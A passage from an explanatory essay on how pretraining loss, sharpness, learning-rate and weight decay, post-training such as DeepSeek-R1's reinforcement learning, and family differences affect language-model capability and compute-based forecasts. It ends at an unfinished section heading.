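After long pretraining the slope is close to zero, which leaves

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

A valley in the loss landscape can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, so only the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning matters.

In an invented example, base model A has a pretraining loss of 2.00 and a curvature of 4, while base model B has a lower loss of 1.95 and a curvature of 16.

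| Distance moved in fine-tuning | Loss of model A afterwards | Loss of model B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.950 |
| 0.05 | 2.005 | 1.970 |
| 0.1 | 2.020 | 2.030 |
| 0.2 | 2.080 | 2.270 |

B stays ahead when fine-tuning moves the models a distance of less than about 0.09. The two are level at that distance, and A is better beyond it. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, so a small lead in pretraining loss can disappear quickly. Researchers call this damage forgetting because the model gets worse at what it learned in pretraining.

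Overtraining results if curvature keeps growing during pretraining while the loss improves more and more slowly. Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the path that fine-tuning took in models with 60 million parameters, and found that it grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

The approximation only holds for small changes to the weights. When Watts and colleagues compared it with the measured loss after fine-tuning, it was accurate for low fine-tuning learning rates and short pretraining. Otherwise it usually overestimated the damage, so it's better to treat it as a rough upper limit. Sharpness also depends on how a network is parameterized, so comparing the sharpness of two different designs is risky.

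Liu and colleagues had already connected sharpness to their results, measuring it by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature over all the parameters. Of the two models with equal loss, the one trained ordinarily had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a third task, while the one put through the spoiling procedure had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The probes used to measure accuracy left the network frozen, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that flatter models have learned more reusable features, but they could prove this only for a very simple artificial language.

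### Why lowering the learning rate makes models sharper

The decay in learning rate that reduces the loss late in pretraining also lets the model settle into a sharper valley. Consider a valley with one parameter, where the loss is ½ × h × x². Here h is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. The slope at x is h × x, so a training step with learning rate r moves the parameter from x to (1 − r × h) × x. If r × h is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further away than it started. Training can therefore only stay in valleys where

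h < 2/r

The curvature can't exceed 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but it can reach 200 at 0.01. Real pretraining uses noisy steps and an optimiser that rescales them, so there is no proof that this limit holds for language models.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the effect in five models with public checkpoints. Measuring curvature directly takes too much compute for models this large, so they estimated sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and recording how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a short decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the decay began and then jumped. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay, and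 not the token count alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence is correlational.

The fine-tuning learning rate matters too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several rates, and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The higher the rate, the more general ability the models had lost. They argue that the change in a model's internal representations grows in proportion to the step size, while the drop in fine-tuning loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.10 and a step of size 2 lowers it by 0.16. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight small steps, a total movement of 8, or five large ones, a total movement of 10. A developer can avoid some of the damage by fine-tuning at a lower rate. It is unclear how much this would reduce performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task,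 because Rofin and colleagues measured the fine-tuning loss only on the training examples.

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, leaving it out should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 350 and 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They compared a constant learning rate with six schedules that lowered it. They then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data, using the best of a range of learning rates. They scored the fine-tuned models by averaging their results on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

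| Model | Schedule | Pretraining loss | Base-model score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Constant rate | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1B | Best result with decay | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| 8B | Constant rate | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B | Best result with decay | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

The rows for decay give the best of the six schedules in each column separately, which favors decay in the comparison. The constant rate still scored higher after fine-tuning at both sizes, despite a worse pretraining loss and base-model score. Models trained with decay ended with two to three times the sharpness of the constant-rate models. Across the 1B models, sharpness and the fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71, though from only a handful of points.

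The gains are small, and the 0.3 points at 1B are less than the usual scatter that Nishida and colleagues found between late checkpoints. The gains came from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the constant-rate 8B model scored 42.7% after fine-tuning, below the best decayed model's 43.7%. The result is more convincing because it recurred. With a mid-training stage added, the constant-rate models scored higher by 0.8 points at 1B and 1.1 at 8B. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the constant-rate 1B model scored higher by 0.7.

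Mid-training also produced the clearest reversal in ranking. One 8B model was pretrained at a constant learning rate, which decayed only in mid-training. It had the lowest loss of all the 8B models, by at least 0.057 nats, and the best scores before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 2.5 points lower than the model whose learning rate never decayed.

Learning-rate decay can't fully explain the effects of overtraining, however. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, every run lowered its learning rate to zero, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Yano and colleagues' results for a 1B model trained at a constant rate also suggest this. With 2 trillion pretraining tokens instead of 350 billion, the model's base score rose from 58.0 to 60.7, but its scores after fine-tuning fell from 35.9% to 34.5% on MMLU and from 43.4% to 38.7% on TruthfulQA. The comparison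 is loose because the longer run used larger batches, and its higher final validation loss suggests that other things differed as well.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is a setting that shrinks most parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. The fraction removed is the learning rate times the weight decay value, so a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual weight decay of 0.1 shrink a parameter by 0.004% per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained five groups of models, varying only weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, six of which required written-out reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

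| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the value that minimised the loss was lower than the value that gave the best fine-tuned model. The 4B group is a weak test because Han and colleagues tried only three values there.

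The last row is the most direct evidence against choosing a model by its loss. Pretraining loss was 2.6088 with weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0, yet the two models with higher loss did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The model with weight decay of 1.0 did so even though it was clearly worse as a base model, averaging 56% on five common benchmarks against 61%.

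These cases are exceptions. Within most groups, a lower pretraining loss still went with better results after fine-tuning, although no group had more than 11 models and the correlation was unstable when Han and colleagues left out individual models. The benefit of higher weight decay was more robust. It held when they changed the pretraining learning rate, and across 216 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay values.

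Han and colleagues mainly measure how well a model learns the new task, which they call plasticity, while Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues mostly measure forgetting, or how much of the old ability survives. These measures can disagree, since a model that changes easily may also lose more. Han and colleagues did not attribute their result to sharpness. They found that a simple classifier can more easily identify sentiment or topic from the internal representations of models with higher weight decay, much as in the probing experiments of Liu and colleagues. They also found that these models overfit less to the pretraining text. It remains open which of these differences, if any, causes the better fine-tuning.

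### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues deliberately changed sharpness using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that makes two calculations per step. The first finds a nearby point where the loss is higher. The second finds the direction that lowers the loss from that point, and SAM then moves the original parameters in that direction. Because loss rises steeply near the bottom of a sharp valley, this pushes training towards flatter ones.

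Models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters were pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens, some with SAM and some with AdamW, the standard optimiser, and then fine-tuned on five datasets. Among the 60-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, when both had learned to write code equally well, fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, or about 80% less forgetting with SAM.

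Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss to check whether SAM looked better only because it learns more slowly, and so stops before a model becomes fragile. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the standard models became more fragile as their loss approached 3.43, while the SAM models did not. This shows directly, on real text, that pretraining loss doesn't capture everything that matters for fine-tuning.

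Simpler changes helped too. A higher peak learning rate reduced forgetting even when it made the pretraining loss worse. Pretraining loss was lowest when the final learning-rate decay took up 20% of training, but fine-tuning worked best with 5%, the shortest decay tested.

SAM roughly doubles the computation each step needs, so Watts and colleagues also tested adding it late in the training of a larger model. They took OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and gave it 50 billion tokens of mid-training, using SAM for one version and the standard method for the other. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. Its score then fell 31% and 22% less than the standard version's after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, and 35% less after fine-tuning on general instructions. The result for a fourth dataset, about music,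 is uncertain because Watts and colleagues report an improvement on all four datasets in their results but none on the music data in their conclusion.

### How large the effects are, and whether they last

Yano and colleagues' 8B run used about eleven times the compute of their 1B run. The extra compute lowered the best pretraining loss by 0.37 nats and raised the constant-rate model's MMLU score after fine-tuning by 6.8 points. Leaving out the decay at 8B raised the average score by 1.1 points, so in this range scale matters several times more than the schedule.

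At 8B, the constant-rate model's loss was 0.127 nats worse than the best decayed model's, a gap about a third the size of the improvement from eleven times the compute. Yet the constant-rate model scored slightly higher after fine-tuning. The loss-to-score curve from one schedule therefore can't predict the fine-tuned scores of models trained with another.

Overtraining hurts performance after fine-tuning about as much as halving compute would, judging by OLMo-1B, which fell back to the level of its 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. That would be a serious waste in one project, but a factor of two is small compared with the thousandfold ranges over which researchers fit scaling laws.

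It's harder to say whether this happens in large models. Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's results after fine-tuning began to decline at about 2,500. If the ratio determines when the decline starts, the 7B model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Meta came close to that ratio with Llama-3-8B, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The largest models have far fewer tokens per parameter because there isn't enough text to reach such a ratio, so overtraining looks more like a problem for small models meant to be cheap to run.

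The other effects might not shrink as models grow. The gain from a constant learning rate was larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and SAM's advantage was larger at 60 and 150 million parameters than at 20 million, but two or three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Han and colleagues expect that for very large models trained for a long time, a markedly lower pretraining loss may help more than plasticity.

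None of these groups pretrained a model with more than 8 billion parameters from scratch, and their post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues say the role of sharpness in reinforcement learning is still unknown.

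## How far post-training moves a fixed base model

In the fine-tuning experiments above, base models with nearly equal loss ended with scores a few points apart. Post-training can move a single base model's score by tens of points. The base model's pretraining loss is fixed before post-training begins, so all of that movement comes from the fourth link.

### Four versions of one model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for a base model and three finished models that DeepSeek built from it. The base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations at 6 operations per active parameter per token.

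DeepSeek-V3, the chat version, had instruction tuning. R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 had several rounds of both.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| IFEval | Obeying instructions about format | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
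| MMLU | Exam questions | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

The AIME figure for V3-Base is the score at the start of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. All four models share one pretraining loss, so a loss-to-score curve predicts the same score for all of them on each benchmark. That prediction could be within 4 points of every version's score on MMLU, but the AIME scores are spread over 64 points.

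Instruction tuning, which usually includes reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer, mostly teaches a model to do what the user asks. The chat version scored 27.5 points higher than the base model on IFEval but only 1.4 points higher on MMLU.

V3 also gained 23.6 points on AIME, but instruction tuning probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) that V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier R1-style model, so the V3 column already reflects some reasoning training.

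### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program checked the final answers, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward for each correct one. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method then compared each answer with the other 15:

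advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of 1% the chance is only 15%. The method therefore depends on what the base model can already do some of the time. DeepSeek similarly says that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

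The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 71.0% for the final score. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easy levels reached 90% or more early in training.

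Old competition problems circulate on the web, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters could not catch paraphrased test questions in the pretraining text. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after training. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3, so the gain from reasoning training also holds on new problems.

Post-training used little extra compute. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Producing R1, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU hours in total. These figures exclude DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

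DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, which limits how much compute R1-Zero's post-training could have used. If every answer had reached the cap, R1-Zero would have trained on about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining tokens. Generating the answers and checking them against a reference copy of the model adds compute, but the total stays below 3% of what pretraining used.

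The largest Delphi model, an open base model from 2026 with about a thirtieth of V3's pretraining compute, also improved a lot with reinforcement learning on mathematics. This is weaker evidence than R1-Zero's because the gain was measured by reward on the training problems, not on a separate test.

### Longer reasoning at answer time

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. When DeepSeek doubled the cap on answer length at step 8,200, both answer length and the AIME score jumped. Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore comes from using more compute on each answer.

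On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model without reasoning training, solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens. The two have different base models, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to response length.

Extra tokens help much less without reasoning training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that the attempts are independent, so none can build on another, whereas a model with reasoning training can notice a mistake and try a different approach within one answer. The same voting method improved R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

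### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on AIME and ten points on MMLU are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing both as an amount of training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. They calculate it in four steps:

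1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute that also uses the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, so most of their estimated gains are lower limits. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain from learning to use these tools was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

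The gain can vary greatly between tests. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many standard language benchmarks. The V3 models' scores also show uneven gains across tests.

Estimating C′ means extending the curve from compute to score, which can go badly wrong. Under the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, −ln Q = A / C^α, the compute-equivalent gain is

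C′ / C = (ln Q ÷ ln Q*)^(1/α)

where Q and Q* are the scores before and after, as fractions. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% would be worth about 800 times the training compute if α were 0.3. With α at 0.2 it would be about 23,000 times, and with α at 0.4 about 150. These exponents are invented, but the spread is a warning against treating any single figure as precise. Epoch AI adds that very large gains describe a purely hypothetical model, since there isn't enough text to pretrain it.

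Epoch AI made a more recent estimate for reasoning models by fitting an S-shaped curve from training compute to score for OpenAI's GPT models, then using it to convert reasoning models' scores into compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the reasoning model o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across the models and benchmarks Epoch AI tested, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of 10. Epoch AI thinks that o1 and similar models used less than 20% more training compute than the chat models they came from.

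Users can switch long reasoning on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helps show how much of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on that reasoning. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. About half of the gain remained with long reasoning switched off, and Epoch AI credits that half to training. But even in that mode, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so longer answers may account for some of that half.

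The central value of 10 could be too low. The GPT models improved through better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so attributing all the improvement to compute overstates its effect. But the estimate comes mainly from mathematics and science, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no benefit from reasoning training, including one in which models guess where a photograph was taken.

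Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the term differently, defining the gain as the extra compute needed to reach the same pretraining loss. That definition works for improvements to the network design, but it misses almost all of the effect of post-training, which is not meant to improve the prediction of ordinary text and often makes it worse.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

If reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a developer can use it to train a better model with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

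Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. If reasoning methods make the $2 million far more productive, the developer can get the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the total cost to about a ninth. The tenfold cut in pretraining spending is a rough figure, and it probably rests on the same analysis as the estimate for o1, so the two aren't independent evidence.

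The lower cost of scaling post-training explains why developers put additional money into it. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its illustration, tripling post-training compute costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining compute costs an extra $400 million.

OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training instead, but Epoch AI suggests this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and carefully made problems, the trials are slower on a large model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Both this explanation and the estimate that GPT-5 used less compute are inferences from outside the company.

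Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. But extra pretraining had still improved GPT-4.5, the larger model, as much as earlier models would suggest. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow fitted a trend from compute to benchmark performance on eight Llama 3 models and extended it to GPT-4.5, which had used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend. Post-training had become a cheaper way to get further improvement.

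Post-training may not remain a small share of training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then raise the total compute of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

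As post-training grows, total training compute becomes a better guide to capability than pretraining compute alone, but it is still incomplete. For R1-Zero, total compute would have risen by less than 3% while the AIME score went up fivefold. The total also excludes the compute used for trial runs and for writing long answers. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once trial runs are included.

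### Strong and weak base models

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as shifting the curve that relates compute to capability, so that the same capability takes less compute. If post-training shifted this curve by the same factor for every base model, its compute-equivalent gain would be constant, base models would keep their order, and forecasters could easily correct for it. Post-training could instead help strong base models more, or bring weak ones level with them.

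DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a much smaller base model, as well as on V3-Base. The gain over each model's ordinary chat version depends on how one measures it.

| AIME 2024 | Qwen2-Math-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chat version | 7.9% | 39.2% |
| Score after reinforcement learning on the base | 22.3% | 77.9% |
| Points gained | 14.4 | 38.7 |
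| Score multiplied by | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of failures removed | 16% | 64% |
| Compute-equivalent gain, if α is 0.3 | 6 | 82 |

The weaker model had the larger relative gain, but the stronger model gained more on every other measure. The compute-equivalent gain under Krajewski's law is larger for V3 with any exponent, as long as it is the same for both models. Two models from different developers can't establish a trend, but Qwen2.5-32B, a base of intermediate size, fits the pattern, reaching 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps. One would also expect stronger bases to gain more if a model can learn from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed.

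Weak models can avoid this limit through distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned six models, without reinforcement learning, on the same 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 or its precursors had written.

| Model before fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
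| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

Distillation closed much of the gap with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, 7 points below R1, whereas the version trained with reinforcement learning alone was 31 points below R1-Zero. Larger models still did better, but the differences were small above 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored within about 5 points of each other on all three tests, although the Qwen model was specialised for mathematics.

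The fine-tuning data came to only about 4.3 billion tokens, which each model was trained on two or three times. The small models' training compute totals exclude the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. Epoch AI raises the same problem for any large model that generates training data for a smaller one.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a wider range of sizes. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion on four business tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. After fine-tuning, the Qwen models' held-out loss on each task fell with model size along the same kind of curve as pretraining loss. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.51 when they adjusted all the parameters, with wide uncertainty because the fit had only six sizes. Larger models thus kept their advantage after identical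 fine-tuning. When they tripled the number of examples for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the loss fell every time, and the size of the drop depended more on the task than on the model. At least in this experiment, extra post-training data helped the smaller models about as much as the larger ones.

After fine-tuning, Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar loss on the tasks, but that doesn't mean they were equally useful. O'Neill and colleagues also had a stronger model grade the answers. Within one model, task and fine-tuning method, runs with lower loss generally got better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The researchers had built the training examples to satisfy the same graders, which should favour such a link. But before fine-tuning, the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks and still got worse grades,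 so the relationship between loss and grades in one family can't be used to rank models from another.

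## Comparing model families at equal compute

Training compute can also rank model families wrongly, as loss did with the Qwen and Llama models. Ruan and colleagues collected the benchmark scores of public base models and estimated their training compute. The table shows six models that used between 7.8 × 10^22 and 10.8 × 10^22 operations.

| Model | Training compute (10^22 operations) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
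|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 | 47.6% | 80.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 9.3 | 32.1% | 47.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 59.8% | 78.5% | 31.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10.6 | 31.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| Yi 6B | 10.8 | 64.1% | 76.6% | 15.9% |

The largest of these runs used only 1.4 times the compute of the smallest, but their MMLU scores range from 31% to 64%. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 7B on another 520 billion tokens, mostly code. The extra training raised the model's HumanEval score by 21 points and lowered its MMLU score by 13.

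The family offset is the difference in capability between two model families at equal training compute. The data mix causes much of it, and post-training can add more. Another cause is how a developer splits compute between parameters and tokens. Meta's OPT-66B has 66 billion parameters but trained on only 180 billion tokens, and it scored 27% on MMLU, barely above chance. Yi 6B used about 1.5 times the compute to train far fewer parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and it scored 64%. But both models scored about 76% on HellaSwag, so the size of an offset depends on the test.

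### Observational scaling laws

A standard scaling law needs many runs with one recipe, and most public families contain only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues instead fitted an observational scaling law, which uses models that other people have already trained. The method rests on their assumption that a few shared capabilities underlie every family's scores, and it has five steps:

1. **Collect scores.** They gathered the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and XWinograd, a test of pronouns in several languages.
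2. **Extract a few components.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores along which the models differ most. Three such sums, S, accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
3. **Fit a line for each family.** For family f, S = θ_f × log C + ν_f, where C is training compute. The slope θ_f is how much capability the family gains from each tenfold increase in compute, if the logarithm is to base 10. The constant ν_f sets the height of the line.
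4. **Predict a harder task.** They fitted score = h × σ(β·S + α), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and h, β and α are constants for the task. One set of constants serves every family.
5. **Convert the result to compute.** They expressed each model's predicted ability on the task as the compute that a reference family, Llama-2, would need to match it.

The first component is close to a weighted average of all eight scores, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Within the families whose compute they could estimate, the first component was roughly linear in log compute, and the linear fit explained more than 90% of the variation. The other two components were also roughly linear in log compute, but the fit was weaker.

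Predicting a score uses only steps 1, 2 and 4. Only steps 3 and 5 need the compute figure, step 3 to check that the components grow with scale and step 5 to change the units. The method therefore works for GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

### Slopes and offsets

The constant ν_f is easy to mistake for the family offset. It is the height of the line where log C is zero, which is a point far below any useful model if C is in units of 10^21 operations. At a given amount of compute, the offset between families A and B is

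S_A − S_B = (θ_A − θ_B) × log C + (ν_A − ν_B)

The capability gap between two families at equal compute is the same at every scale only if their slopes are equal. Suppose that one capability determines success on a task, and that it follows 2.0 × log C − 6.0 in family A and 1.5 × log C − 4.7 in family B. These numbers are invented, and each family's score comes from applying the S-shaped function to its capability.

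| Training compute | Family A's capability | Family B's capability | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | −4.0 | −3.2 | 2% | 4% |
| 10^23 | −2.0 | −1.7 | 12% | 15% |
| 10^24 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 50% | 45% |

Family B's recipe is better for small models but worse for large ones, so a comparison at 10^22 operations would pick the wrong family for a run a hundred times larger. With only three to five models in a family, a small error in one score can also noticeably tilt the fitted line, and the resulting error in its predictions grows with distance from the data.

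Ruan and colleagues found signs of such differences in how much models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, began to benefit at a smaller scale than most families, but their benefit grew more slowly with compute. DeepSeek's code models behaved similarly.

### Equivalent compute

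Since capability units mean little by themselves, Ruan and colleagues convert them into compute. Combining the lines from step 3 with the weights from step 4 gives a straight line for each family on each task:

P = β·S + α = w_f × log C + b_f

Here P is the model's combined capability for the task, w_f = β·θ_f is the family's slope on that task, and b_f is its constant. To find the compute at which the reference family would reach the same P, solve for C:

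log C_equivalent = (P − b_f) / w_f

A gap of ΔP between two models therefore corresponds to a factor of 10^(ΔP / w_f) in the reference family's compute. The divisor is the task slope w_f, which combines the components, not θ_f itself. For unscrambling words, the fitted Llama-2 slope is 2.00 per tenfold compute. A model that is 0.6 ahead of a Llama-2 model on this scale, such as one scoring 44% when the Llama-2 model scores 30%, is therefore ahead by a factor of 10^(0.6/2.00), or about 2, in Llama-2 compute.

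The same gap of 0.6 would correspond to a factor of about 3.6 in compute on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting, where the slope is 1.09, but only 1.3 on three-digit subtraction, where the slope is 5.50. The compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues is the same kind of conversion and has the same weakness, which is that a shallow slope turns a small gap in scores into a large factor.

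The published formulas also give the equivalent compute of the six models above. The table shows it as a multiple of the compute each model actually used.

| Model | GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Yi 6B | 3.2 | 1.0 |

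By this measure, a Llama-2 model would need over three times Yi's compute to match Yi on word problems, but the same compute to match it on multiplication. To match CodeLlama, it would need half of CodeLlama's compute on word problems and one and a half times as much on multiplication. These multiples are predictions of ability on the two tasks, based on the models' other benchmark scores. But they show that a statement such as "family A is three times as efficient as family B" is incomplete unless it names the task.

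Equivalent compute can also omit some of the compute that went into a model. Phi looks exceptionally efficient, but Ruan and colleagues point out that their estimate excludes the compute other models used to write Phi's training text.

### Predictions for models outside the fit

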